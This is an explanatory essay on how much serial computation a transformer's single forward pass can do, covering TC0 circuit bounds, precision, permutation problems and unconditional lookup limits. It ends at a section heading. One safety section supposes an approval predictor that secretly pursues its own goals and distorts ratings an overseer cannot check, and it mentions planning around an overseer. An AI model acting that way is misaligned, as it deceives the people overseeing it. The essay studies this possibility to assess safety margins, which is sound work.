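# How much serial search a transformer can do in one forward pass

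## What happens in one forward pass, and what serial search is

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Almost all large language models are transformers, including the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network predicts the next token, the program running it appends that token to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. Each run, from the input tokens to the prediction of the next one, is called a forward pass.

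Every forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers. The network can do a huge number of calculations in parallel within a layer, but the number of layers limits how many steps it can do one after another. Computer scientists developed a mathematical theory of this kind of limit decades before transformers existed, and they now apply it to language models. People who work on AI safety care about the limit because they can read what a model writes, but what it works out within a pass exists only as numbers that are hard to interpret.

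### From tokens to a prediction

A forward pass starts by replacing each token with a vector called its embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A prompt of twelve tokens becomes twelve vectors, and the network keeps one vector per position throughout the pass. The vectors then go through a stack of blocks, which most papers call layers. Each block contains attention, a feed-forward module, normalization and shortcut connections (Raschka, *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*). Normalization keeps the numbers in a workable range, and the shortcut connections add a module's output to its input, which preserves earlier information. Attention and the feed-forward module do most of the computation.

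Attention carries information between positions, and no other part of the block does. For a position i the network computes a query vector, and for every position j up to and including i it computes a key vector and a value vector v(j). It compares the query with each key, turns the resulting scores into weights w(i, j) that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values:

w(i, 1)·v(1) + w(i, 2)·v(2) + … + w(i, i)·v(i)

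When nearly all the weight falls on one position, attention is effectively a lookup. If the prompt contains a list of names and phone numbers and the last token is a name, attention can put its weight on the matching entry and copy the number. The sum excludes positions after i, so no information flows backward through the text. Each layer runs many of these lookups at once, in separate attention heads. The feed-forward module then transforms the vector at each position separately. After layer L, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program picks a token.

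One line captures how all these vectors depend on each other. Write h(i, l) for the vector at position i after layer l, and F_l for whatever layer l computes:

h(i, l) = F_l( h(1, l−1), h(2, l−1), …, h(i, l−1) )

Each vector depends only on vectors one layer down, at the same position or earlier ones. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) picture the layers stacked vertically and the text running left to right, so information can travel only up or to the right. Suppose a useful intermediate result first appears at layer 40, above the third word of the prompt. Later words can use it only from layer 41 onward. In a 50-layer network, that leaves ten layers that can use it.

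This is why a longer prompt adds width, the computing that happens at the same time, but almost no depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another. A 50-layer network computes 50,000 of the vectors h(i, l) for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 500,000 for a prompt of 10,000 tokens. The longest chain of layers that depend on one another is 50 in both cases. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a three-layer network, in which information takes at most three steps however many tokens the input has. More attention heads and longer vectors also add width. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) concludes more generally that a fixed stack of layers gives a fixed sequential depth.

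The "almost" is there because averaging over more positions means adding more numbers, and a longer sum takes slightly more steps. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found that even going from one token of context to a billion would less than double the depth of a network whose vectors have 4,000 numbers. For a standard transformer, they treat depth as roughly proportional to the number of layers.

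A model can get more depth by writing, since each token it produces enters the next pass at the first layer. Some designs also run the same layers several times before producing a token. The press has reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does this, though Raschka notes that OpenAI has not confirmed it. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. So even if the report is right, the number of steps in a pass has changed much less than the models' abilities have.

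### Serial and parallel search

Search here means proposing candidates, evaluating them and choosing one. A navigation app searches over routes, and a chess program searches over moves. Internal optimization is when a neural network searches during its own computation, selecting outputs or plans by how well they serve some objective. How much depth a search needs depends on how its steps rely on each other's results.

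A building has eight numbered rooms, each with a one-way door to another room. Room 1 leads to room 5, 2 to 7, 3 to 6, 4 to 1, 5 to 8, 6 to 4, 7 to 3 and 8 to 2. Someone starts in room 3 and goes through four doors. To find out where they end up, we follow the doors in order, from 3 to 6, 6 to 4, 4 to 1, and 1 to 5. We can't tell which door comes second until we know that the first one leads to room 6.

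A different question about the same building is which room's door leads to room 2. Eight people, one in each room, can check their doors at the same time, and the person in room 8 will find that theirs does. With a million rooms and a million people, this would take no longer. This is parallel search, which evaluates many candidates at the same time and picks the best. In serial search, each step depends on what earlier steps found, and the four-door walk is about the simplest example.

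Most real searches mix parallel and serial work. Suppose the task is to find a starting room from which going through four doors leads to room 2. If there are eight rooms, eight people can set out at once, one from each room, and after four doors the person who started in room 4 is in room 2. Using eight people allows every starting room to be tried at the same time, but each person must still go through all four doors before anyone can tell whether their starting room was right. Similarly, a wide, shallow network can compare a huge number of options if judging each one takes few serial steps.

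Width can sometimes substitute for depth, though. Each of the eight people can look into the room their door leads to, read where that room's door leads, and post the result on their own wall. Each notice then gives the room two doors ahead. Room 3's notice points to room 4, and room 4's points to room 5, so the four-door walk from room 3 takes two jumps. If everyone repeats the process using the notices instead of the doors, each notice covers four doors, then eight. Ten rounds cover 1,024 doors. However, everyone has to work in every round, even though only one walk was wanted. A problem that looks like a chain of a thousand steps may have a route only ten steps long, so the depth a problem needs can't be inferred from the obvious way of solving it.

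*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses Sudoku to illustrate the same distinction. A solver can fill in many of the blanks in an easy puzzle independently, while each blank in a hard puzzle depends on others. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra helpers speed up only the stack.

### Circuits and complexity classes

Theorists describe computations as circuits to say exactly how much depth a problem needs. A circuit is a network of gates joined by wires, with no loops. Each gate performs one simple operation on its inputs, such as AND, which outputs 1 when all of its inputs are 1. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that with one processor per gate, the running time would be proportional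 to the depth. Depth therefore measures the serial part of a computation, while size limits how much work can be done in parallel.

He and colleagues illustrate this with three circuits that each combine eight inputs. A chain that takes in one input at a time has depth seven. A tree that combines the inputs in pairs, then pairs of pairs, has depth three. A single wide gate that takes all eight inputs at once has depth one, but it works only when the answer depends on counts alone, as in "are most of these inputs 1?"

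A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, but a problem such as addition can have inputs of any length. Theorists therefore use a family of circuits, one for each input length n, and ask how depth and size grow with n. They usually require the size to be polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. Without this limit, a circuit could compute any function in very few steps by using a giant lookup table. The classes below matter most for transformers.

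| Class | What can solve the problems in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, with AND, OR and NOT gates that take any number of inputs | Adding two n-bit numbers |
| TC0 | The same circuits with majority gates as well, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1 | Parity: is the number of 1s in a string odd? |
| NC1 | Polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with at most two inputs each, whose depth grows with the logarithm of n | Tracking the order of five cups through n shuffles |
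| P | Ordinary step-by-step programs whose running time is polynomial in n | Finding the shortest route on a road map |
| P-complete (the hardest problems in P) | The same programs; a fast parallel method for one of these problems would give one for everything in P | Working out the output of a given circuit on a given input |

Multi-digit addition can be done in parallel, although the method children learn works through the columns one at a time, carrying from right to left. A column receives a carry exactly when some column to its right produces one and every column in between passes it on, and a circuit can check this condition for all columns at once. Yuan and colleagues list multi-digit addition among the things a constant-depth transformer cannot compute, but the circuit bounds do not support that claim, since addition is in the smallest class in the table.

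Each of AC0, TC0, NC1 and P contains the one before it. TC0 is proven to be larger than AC0, because it contains parity, which no AC0 circuit family can compute. Nearly everyone in the field believes that NC1 is larger than TC0 and that P is larger than NC1, but neither has been proved. The results of He and colleagues about the most serial tasks assume that NC1 is larger than TC0.

The room walk falls between NC1 and the P-complete problems. It can be parallelized, since using the notices on the walls solves it in a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the number of doors, but nobody knows a constant-depth circuit for it. The standard P-complete problem is evaluating a circuit, which resembles the walk except that each gate depends on two earlier results, while each room leads to one next room. This difference seems to make the shortcut fail, because a jump of a thousand doors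 can be recorded as one room number, but a summary of a thousand gates may have to track a great many inputs.

Papers differ on which of these problems count as "serial". Liu and colleagues call a problem "inherently serial" only if circuits cannot solve it even when their depth grows with a power of the logarithm of n, so the room walk counts as parallel. He and colleagues use the phrase for anything that constant-depth circuits cannot solve on every input, which very probably includes the walk. Constant depth is the relevant limit for a single forward pass, because the number of layers stays fixed as the prompt grows.

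All these classes concern inputs of growing length. If the conjectures hold, a network of fixed depth and reasonable size must start to make mistakes at some length, but this doesn't show that an 80-layer network fails on a walk of twenty doors. The classes also concern the worst case. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may handle most of the instances that come up in practice, or get close enough to the right answer to be useful.

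### Why the limit matters for safety

Suppose a developer trains a network, called an approval predictor, only to predict how a human overseer would rate a proposed action, and a system then carries out the actions with the highest predicted ratings. The predictor isn't designed to have goals, but training constrains its predictions without determining how it computes them. Training might therefore produce a network that reasons toward its own goals within each forward pass. It would predict accurately as long as accuracy served those goals, and distort a rating when that would serve them better. The overseer would see the rating but couldn't see the reasoning behind it.

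Some people hope that a transformer's limited depth prevents it from working toward a goal within one forward pass. That usually requires thinking ahead, where each step depends on the last, and a forward pass can fit only a limited number of those steps. Some theory supports this hope. In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis studied planning in Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of situations where each action changes what is possible next. If widely held conjectures are right, low-depth circuits cannot solve that planning problem in general. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do a lot of planning within one pass. The caveats about growing inputs and worst cases also apply to their inference, and it doesn't rule out a small amount of planning.

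The hope also explains the reaction to the reports about Astra's design in September 2026. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, Kahn (2026) described fears that the model was a dangerous step toward systems whose reasoning people cannot read. If a network is safe partly because it is shallow, it matters how much serial search one forward pass can do and how much a harmful plan would require.

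## Why a single pass is no stronger than a constant-depth circuit

A transformer's layers run one after another, and each layer does much more than a single gate. It multiplies long lists of numbers, takes exponentials, averages over every position in the prompt and divides. Some of this arithmetic looks serial. In long division, for example, each digit of the answer depends on the remainder from the digit before. If a layer's arithmetic needed a long chain of dependent steps like this, even a network with few layers might be able to do a long serial search.

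*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that for any transformer with a fixed number of layers, a family of TC0 circuits produces the same outputs. TC0 circuits have constant depth and polynomial size, and their gates can count. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the network have a bit length proportional to the logarithm of the prompt length n. So if no TC0 family solves a problem, no such transformer solves it in a single pass at every input length.

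### Building a circuit for one layer

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that proofs of this kind usually build a small circuit for each operation in a layer, connect these circuits, and repeat for every layer. Merrill and Sabharwal need only two kinds of circuit, one that looks up answers in a table and one that adds.

The table works for any function of a few bits. Three bits, for example, have eight possible values. A circuit can use one AND gate per value, which outputs 1 only when the input has that value, and one OR gate per output bit, which combines the AND gates for the values where that bit should be 1. Including NOT gates, the circuit has depth three, however complicated the function is. With b input bits the table needs 2^b AND gates, which is usually far too many. But if b is c·log n (in base 2), then 2^b equals n^c, which is polynomial.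 A circuit can therefore use tables to multiply or divide two numbers of this precision, or take an exponential, in depth three.

Attention also has to add up n numbers, one for each position, which together have too many bits for a table. The circuit can add them with threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 when at least t of its inputs are 1, and a majority gate with some constant inputs can do the same. If a bit worth 2 is connected to the gate twice, a bit worth 4 four times, and so on, the gate tests whether the total is at least t. For the numbers 2, 3 and 1, gates for every t from 1 to 9 can run at the same time. Those up to 6 output 1 and the others output 0, so the total is 6. If there are n numbers of at most n^c each, the total is at most n^(c+1), so a polynomial number of gates is enough to cover every possible total.

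Merrill and Sabharwal use floating-point numbers of the form m·2^e, where m is a short number and e is an exponent. These numbers have too wide a range for the circuit to test every possible total, so it converts each one to a long integer, adds the integers exactly using a known constant-depth method, and cuts the sum back to c·log n bits.

The tables are enough to prove the theorem, but they would be far too large for a real network, because the proof treats the whole vector at a position as one string of c·log n bits. A vector of 4,000 numbers with 16 bits each has 64,000 bits, so a table for comparing two vectors has 2^128,000 rows. For a prompt of n = 1 million tokens, that is about n^6,400 rows. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) avoids the tables by building circuits for the arithmetic, and lets each number have polynomially many bits.

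| Operation in a layer | How a constant-depth circuit does it |
|---|---|
| Dot product of a query and a key | Multiplies all pairs of entries at once, then adds the products |
| Exponential of each score | Computes the terms of a power series at once, then adds them |
| Softmax sum over n positions | Adds n numbers with threshold gates |
| Division by that sum | Uses a constant-depth division circuit |
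| Normalization | Gets the mean and variance from sums, the square root from a power series, then divides |
| Feed-forward block | Multiplies and adds as for a dot product, and compares each result with zero |

Multiplying two long numbers means adding shifted copies of one of them, so a circuit that can add many numbers can also multiply. AC0 circuits, which have no gates that count, can't multiply, and a decimal example suggests why. The product 1011 × 1111 is 1123221, and its middle digit, 3, is the number of 1s in 1011. Lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science, IISc (2015), use a binary version of this method, with gaps between the digits to keep carries from interfering. A circuit that multiplies could then tell whether the number of 1s is odd, which no AC0 family can do.

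Multiplying n numbers together is harder, and the main idea is to work with remainders. Modulo a small prime, every nonzero number is a power of one fixed number, so a circuit can multiply by looking up exponents in a small table and adding them. The remainders for enough primes determine the product, although converting them back to ordinary digits takes a lot of work. Division then follows from the series 1/(1−u) = 1 + u + u² + …, because each power of u is a product. Hesse, Allender and Barrington (2014), in *Corrigendum to “Uniform constant-depth threshold circuits for division and iterated multiplication”*, restate their 2002 theorem that division is in TC0, which means that division doesn't require the serial steps of the digit-by-digit method.

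The circuit can compute exponentials with the same tools. For e^5, it first subtracts log 2 (about 0.693) as many times as possible. Subtracting it seven times leaves 0.148, so e^5 is 2^7 times e^0.148. The series for e^r is 1 + r + r²/2 + r³/6 + …, and with r = 0.148 the first four terms already give 148.41 for e^5, which is correct to two decimal places. The number of terms grows only in proportion to the number of bits the circuit needs, and the circuit can compute all the terms at the same time and then add them. The square root in normalization has a similar series. Normalization also adds a small positive constant to the variance before taking the root, which keeps the circuit from dividing by something close to zero.

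With polynomially many bits, the softmax sum needs special handling because the exponents of two numbers can be very far apart. Chiang's circuit groups numbers of similar size into blocks and adds each block exactly. The largest block total determines the rounded sum, unless it lies exactly halfway between two numbers that the format can represent. In that case, the sign of the next block total determines which way to round.

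### Stacking the layers

The circuit for each layer takes its inputs from the circuit for the layer below, so their depths add up. Let D be the depth of the circuit that adds n numbers. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, computing the attention scores takes depth 3 and adding them takes D. Dividing by the sum and multiplying by the values takes another 3, and adding the results takes D again. The rest of the layer, including normalization and the feed-forward block, takes 3. With 3 more for the embeddings, a network of L layers has a circuit of depth

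3 + (9 + 2D)·L

If D were 10, an 80-layer network would have a circuit of depth 2,323. A longer prompt needs more gates, because the circuit handles more positions, but the depth stays the same, since n does not appear in the formula.

Common design changes don't remove this limit. Yuan and colleagues consider mixture-of-experts layers, which use only some of the network's weights for each token, and sparse attention, which compares fewer pairs of positions. Both reduce the computation a network needs but don't add depth.

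A fixed number of passes also stays within TC0. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a system that samples many chains of thought and takes a majority vote on the answer. If each chain has at most a fixed number of tokens and there are polynomially many chains, one TC0 circuit family can simulate the whole system. The chains run in parallel and the vote only requires counting, so repeated sampling adds at most constant depth.

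The bound can't get much tighter, because transformers can also simulate threshold circuits. Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer with 2d layers that can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth d when the prompt contains a description of it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, prove that transformers with logarithmic precision solve exactly the problems in TC0 if the length of their vectors may grow polynomially with n. They also prove that transformers can't solve all of these problems if the length grows only logarithmically, so longer vectors can help, but polynomial growth never takes a transformer beyond TC0.

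### How precision changes the bound

Logarithmic precision is just enough to write down a position in the prompt, which takes 20 bits for a million positions. Chiang's circuits show that the bound still holds when a network calculates more precisely, even with polynomially many bits.

Chiang also proves a version that limits the size of the errors instead of the number of bits. It approximates each step of a transformer that computes with exact real numbers. Small errors of at most δ in the scores and exponentials change an attention weight by at most 16δ, and summing over n positions multiplies errors by at most n. Over a fixed number of layers, the total error grows by a polynomial factor, which a few more digits at the start can offset. So if the exact transformer separates "yes" from "no" by a margin that shrinks no faster than exponentially with input length, the problem it solves is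 still in TC0. Chiang acknowledges that these levels of precision are far beyond what is practical.

Real networks instead use a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 32, however long the prompt is, and this makes counting unreliable. In the 16-bit half-precision format, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so a running count increasing by one gets stuck there. In the usual 32-bit format, it gets stuck at 16,777,216. Li and colleagues prove that with fixed precision and rounding after every addition, the bound tightens from TC0 to AC0, whose circuits can't count.

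Their proof uses the fact that rounding preserves order. If one running total is at least as large as another, it still is after you add the same number to both and round. Adding the same number repeatedly therefore moves the total in one direction until it stops changing. Tracking whether a count is odd or even would require the total to keep switching back and forth, which a rounded sum can't do. Li and colleagues show that AC0 circuits can compute any sum of this kind.

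For prompts of ordinary length, though, TC0 better describes what a network can do. The depth of Li and colleagues' AC0 circuits is constant, but it can be enormous because it depends on how many values a number can take, which is about four billion at 32 bits. A network can also count correctly up to large numbers before limited precision stops it.

The theory doesn't fully cover real hardware, which rounds during a sum. Merrill and Sabharwal, like Chiang, assume that the network adds n numbers exactly and rounds only the total. For logarithmic precision with rounding after every addition, Li and colleagues prove the TC0 bound for fixed-point numbers, which have no exponent, but leave the floating-point case open. They also assume that numbers are added one at a time, although a computer may add them in pairs and then add the resulting sums in pairs.

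A single bit of precision can still determine whether a transformer can do a particular task. *Every Bit Counts* (2026) proves that for every p, the kind of transformer it studies can use p bits per number to check whether two strings of a certain length are equal, but can't do so with p − 1 bits.

Unlimited precision also raises the issue of uniformity. If the circuits for different input lengths can be unrelated, their designer can build in answers that no computer could work out, such as whether the nth program in some list ever halts, where n is the input length. In a uniform family, one simple program must produce the circuit for every n, which rules this out. Merrill and Sabharwal's circuits are uniform because a transformer uses the same weights at every position and for every prompt length. The "DLOGTIME" in Chiang's title refers to a stricter version, in which a program must be able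 to answer any question about the circuit in time proportional to log n.

A transformer whose weights are exact real numbers can break uniformity. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses as a weight the probability that a random program halts, a number whose digits no computer can generate. The transformer accepts a string of 0s and 1s if the fraction of 1s is below this probability. No program solves this problem for every length, but one threshold gate is enough for any single length, because the gate only has to check whether the number of 1s is below a fixed cutoff. The transformer's extra power comes from the information in the weight's endless digits, without any added depth.

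### From the theorem to a real model

Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their result is asymptotic, meaning it applies only to prompts that are long enough. The result doesn't include a specific length, so on a problem outside TC0 the first mistakes could come at 50 tokens or at 50 million. In He and colleagues' version, the length at which accuracy must fall depends on the depth and size of the circuit that matches the network.

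They also looked for this point in small trained networks. The task was to combine a sequence of 8 to 128 elements of a finite group, which is much like tracking cups through a series of shuffles. Without a chain of thought, accuracy stayed high up to some length and then collapsed. That length was greater in networks with more layers. This fits the theory, but we can't infer from a small network's result on one task where a leading model would fail on another.

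Using the bound to show that transformers can't do a task usually requires an unproved conjecture, such as that NC1 is larger than TC0. Dooley and colleagues explain why a proof without conjectures is hard to find. Lijie Chen and colleagues have shown that a transformer with 6L layers can simulate any depth-L circuit whose gates depend only on how many of their inputs are 1. A strong enough proof that transformers can't do some task would therefore show that those circuits can't do it either, which would be a breakthrough in complexity theory.

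Training can't change the bound, because the theorem covers every possible setting of the weights. More data or reinforcement learning may change which function an approval predictor computes in one pass, and may teach it to use its layers better, but the function remains in TC0. The bound is unusual among assurances in AI safety because it holds even if training has given the network goals that nobody intended, so long as the number of layers is fixed and the network runs once. But it restricts only the form of the computation, not its purpose, so a harmful computation in TC0 is just as possible as a useful one.

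### Could a real model use a lookup table?

One objection is that real models can receive only finitely many prompts, because their vocabulary and prompt length are limited. A depth-three circuit could answer all of them correctly using a lookup table with one row for each prompt. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it only restricts how circuits grow as prompts get longer.

The table quickly becomes too large to store. A trillion 16-bit weights contain 1.6 × 10^13 bits, enough to store a yes or no for every 43-bit string, and each further bit of input doubles the table. Suppose the building with the one-way doors has twenty rooms. The doors can be arranged in 19^20 ways, or about 4 × 10^25. Storing one bit for each arrangement would take more than two trillion times as many bits as the weights contain. A network that handles such buildings reliably must therefore calculate the answer,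 so its depth matters.

Dooley and colleagues show that ordinary feed-forward blocks can't fit every possible lookup table into a few weights, even if those weights have infinitely many digits. They discuss an earlier construction in which a transformer packs a whole string into one number and its feed-forward block looks up the answer. To show that this can't work for every table, they use the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which a network can produce every pattern of yes and no answers as its weights vary. Storing arbitrary answers for all strings of n bits requires a VC dimension of 2^n, but a transformer of fixed size reaches at most a constant times n^4. For n = 100, n^4 is 100 million, while 2^100 is about 10^30.

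This proof does not cover rounding, which real hardware does constantly and which a network could in principle exploit. Dooley and colleagues reply that developers routinely convert trained models to lower-precision numbers without a catastrophic loss of accuracy, which would be surprising if the models relied on the details of rounding. This is good evidence about the converted models, but it does not prove that training could never produce a model that relies on rounding.

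A finite network can avoid the size limits of a lookup table by using a parallel method whose depth grows slowly. The notices on the walls, for example, cover a walk of 1,024 doors in ten rounds. An 80-layer network can fit ten rounds if each takes at most eight layers. Whether a real network can finish a particular search in one pass depends on whether the search has such a method and on how many layers each round takes.

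## Problems that need more steps than one pass has

Nobody has found a constant-depth circuit that tracks five cups through a long series of shuffles. Theorists often use this problem to study what a single pass can't do, because a constant-depth circuit for it would mean that every problem in NC1 has one too.

### Multiplying permutations

Each shuffle is a permutation, a rule for where the cup in each position goes. Five cups have 120 permutations, which form a group called S5. Half of them are even, meaning that an even number of swaps produces them, and these 60 form a smaller group called A5. To multiply permutations, we carry them out one after another and find the single permutation with the same effect.

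Here are two permutations from A5. A moves the cup in position 1 to position 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. B moves 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 3.

| Starting position | After A | After A, then B | After B | After B, then A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The cup that starts in position 3 ends in position 1 if shuffle A comes first and in position 4 if shuffle B does, so counting how often each shuffle occurs isn't enough to tell where the cup ends up. Counting is enough for turns of a clock hand, because their order makes no difference, and a circuit with majority gates can add them all up at once. Constant-depth threshold circuits can also multiply in any solvable group, meaning one that breaks down into a few stages where order doesn't matter. A5 is the smallest group that isn't solvable.

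In 1989 David Barrington proved that multiplying a list of permutations from A5 is complete for NC1. This means the problem is in NC1 and very simple circuits can translate every other NC1 problem into it. As He et al. note, the same is true of every fixed finite group that isn't solvable, including S5.

The proof uses shuffles to carry out logic. Suppose A⁻¹ and B⁻¹ are the shuffles that undo A and B. Doing A, B, A⁻¹ and B⁻¹ in that order moves the cup at position 2 to 3, the cup at 3 to 5, and the cup at 5 to 2. If we leave out A and A⁻¹, then B and B⁻¹ cancel and nothing moves, and the same happens if we leave out B and B⁻¹. So if we do the A steps only when one input bit is 1 and the B steps only when another is 1, the cups move only when both bits are 1, which makes the sequence an AND gate. For a NOT gate, we add one fixed shuffle that undoes the movement, so that the cups move only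 when the bit is 0.

The AND sequence rotates three positions, as A and B do, so after renumbering the positions we can use it as an input to another gate. Each gate uses both input sequences twice, so each level of gates makes the list about four times longer. A circuit of depth c·log n therefore becomes a list of about 4^(c·log n) = n^(2c) shuffles, which is polynomial. With only four cups the trick fails, because the sequence produces at most a pair of swaps, and the order of such pairs doesn't matter.

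Constant-depth threshold circuits that multiply lists of elements of A5 would therefore make TC0 equal to NC1. TC0 circuits can compute anything that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute in one pass, so no such transformer can multiply lists of every length in one pass unless the two classes are equal.

### Mazes, games and plans

Graph connectivity is closer to what people usually mean by search. The input lists the corridors of a maze, and the question is whether any route leads from the entrance to the exit. This is at least as hard as the cup problem, because we can draw a series of shuffles as a maze. The maze for n shuffles has n + 1 columns of five points, one for each cup position. Each point connects to the point in the next column where the next shuffle moves the cup at that position. A route leads from point 3 in the first column to point 1 in the last exactly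 when the shuffles move the cup from position 3 to position 1. A constant-depth circuit for mazes could therefore track all the cups by checking every pair of start and end positions at once.

Circuit evaluation, which is P-complete, is probably harder to parallelize than either problem. It is also a kind of search, because it amounts to finding out who can force a win in a two-player game. In the game for the circuit (w OR x) AND (y OR z), the opponent picks one side of the AND, and then the player picks one of the two inputs on that side and wins if it is 1. If only w is 1, the opponent picks the side with y and z, and the player loses. The player can force a win exactly when the circuit outputs 1. The same construction works for larger circuits, so finding out who can force a win is P-complete when the input lists every position in the game.

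If a coin toss replaces the opponent, the game becomes a Markov decision process. If only w is 1, the best player now wins half the time, and the player can guarantee a win exactly when the circuit outputs 1. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each situation, and Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best policy for a Markov decision process is P-complete. The argument that a shallow network would struggle to plan relies on this result.

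Their result leaves room for some planning. They also proved that the problem parallelizes well when the outcome of every action is certain. In the coin game, the player may still win with probability 1 − 1/2^k when the circuit outputs 0, where k is the number of coin tosses. Finding the exact answer then means telling a certain win from a nearly certain one, and a planner that accepts a nearly certain win may need much less depth. This leeway disappears when there is an opponent, because the player either can force a win or can't. A network planning around an overseer who might react in several ways has a problem more like the game with an opponent, although a short plan of this kind could still fit into one pass.

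### What these results assume

The conjectures behind these limits differ in strength, and two of the limits below need none.

| What one pass can't do at every prompt length | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|
| Parity, if the precision is fixed and the network rounds after each addition | Nothing unproved |
| L dependent table lookups, if the network has L layers and short vectors | Nothing unproved |
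| Circuit evaluation and planning in Markov decision processes | P is larger than TC0 |
| Multiplication in A5 and graph connectivity | NC1 is larger than TC0 |

P contains NC1, so if NC1 is larger than TC0, P is too. The limit on planning therefore depends on a weaker assumption than the limit on shuffles, and would still hold if someone found a constant-depth circuit for A5.

The parity result does not depend on unproven assumptions, but it barely limits transformers on inputs of ordinary length. He and colleagues trained 18 small transformers to compute parity without a chain of thought, and 15 of them got at least 99.7% of the answers right.

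The other conjectures are hard to prove because the best lower bounds for threshold circuits are weak. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved in 1997 that a depth-d threshold circuit for parity needs n^(1 + c^−d) wires, with c about 2.41, according to *TC0 wires*, an entry in a catalog of open problems. At depth 10 the exponent is about 1.00015, so the bound for an input of a million bits is roughly 1,002,000 wires, ignoring constant factors. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) point out in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* that simulating a single attention layer takes at least about n² wires, which is a trillion for the same input. The known bounds are therefore far too low to rule out a circuit the size of a transformer.

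In 2026 AI systems proved several long-standing conjectures about computation, but by late November none of the major results had separated TC0 from NC1. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) treats the separation as unproved, as did He and colleagues in September. The separation also isn't among the 40 groups of computer science results in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists what an internal OpenAI model had produced by October 7.

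On November 23 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP for circuits that only add and multiply. Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that such circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones, so the result doesn't give a separation for ordinary circuits. Even a proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't settle whether TC0 equals NC1, because both classes are inside P.

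The exponential time hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle with n variables, needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. Researchers had derived many hardness results from it. In October 2026, OpenAI disproved it with a faster algorithm (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson wrote that this lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that VP ≠ VNP brought it back to 96%. The refutation doesn't bear directly on TC0 and NC1, but it shows that a conjecture many experts relied on can be wrong.

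### A limit that needs no conjecture

Chen and colleagues proved the first unconditional limit for multi-layer transformers. It applies to decoders, in which each position can read only itself and earlier positions, as in nearly all large language models. The task is a series of table lookups. With three lookups, the prompt contains, in order, table 3, table 2, table 1, a starting value, and a token with two codes, w₁ and w₂. The network must look up the starting value in table 1, then the result together with w₁ in table 2, and then the new result together with w₂ in table 3.

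The order of the tables prevents the shortcut that worked for the room walk, where notices on the walls gave the room two doors ahead. An entry in table 2 can attend to table 3, which comes earlier in the prompt, but the right entry in table 3 depends on w₂, which comes at the end. The vector for the entry in table 2 would therefore have to hold a result for every possible w₂, and Chen and colleagues make the tables too large for those results to fit.

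Let H be the number of attention heads, d the length of each head's vector and p the number of bits per number, so that H·d·p is the number of bits in the vector at each position. Chen and colleagues prove that an L-layer decoder can't do L lookups correctly on every prompt of n tokens if

H·d·p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

A decoder with L + 1 layers can do the task with vectors whose length grows only as a power of log n.

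The proof treats each table as a person and each layer as a round of messages. The messages that reach the final token in each round are much shorter than the tables, so many versions of a table must lead to identical messages. Chen and colleagues show by induction that after each round, many possible tables for the remaining lookups are still consistent with everything the earlier people have received. After L rounds, two versions of the last table lead to the same messages but have different correct answers. The final token produces the same output for both, so it is wrong for one of them.

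The limit in this argument comes entirely from how much information can move in each layer, not from how hard any calculation is. The feed-forward block in this model can compute any function, even one that would take a real computer forever, so clever arithmetic within a layer can't get around the limit.

However, the theorem applies only to impractically long prompts. With two layers the exponent is 1/256, so for a vector of 64,000 bits the prompt must have at least 64,000^256 tokens, a number with more than 1,200 digits. With more layers, the prompt must be much longer still. The theorem also doesn't cover encoders, in which each position can read the whole prompt. Encoders need only about log L layers for the task, and the obstacle from circuit theory to unconditional proofs still applies to them. The theorem shows that an extra layer can do something that moderately longer vectors can't,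 but it doesn't limit any model in use.

### How often a single pass must fail

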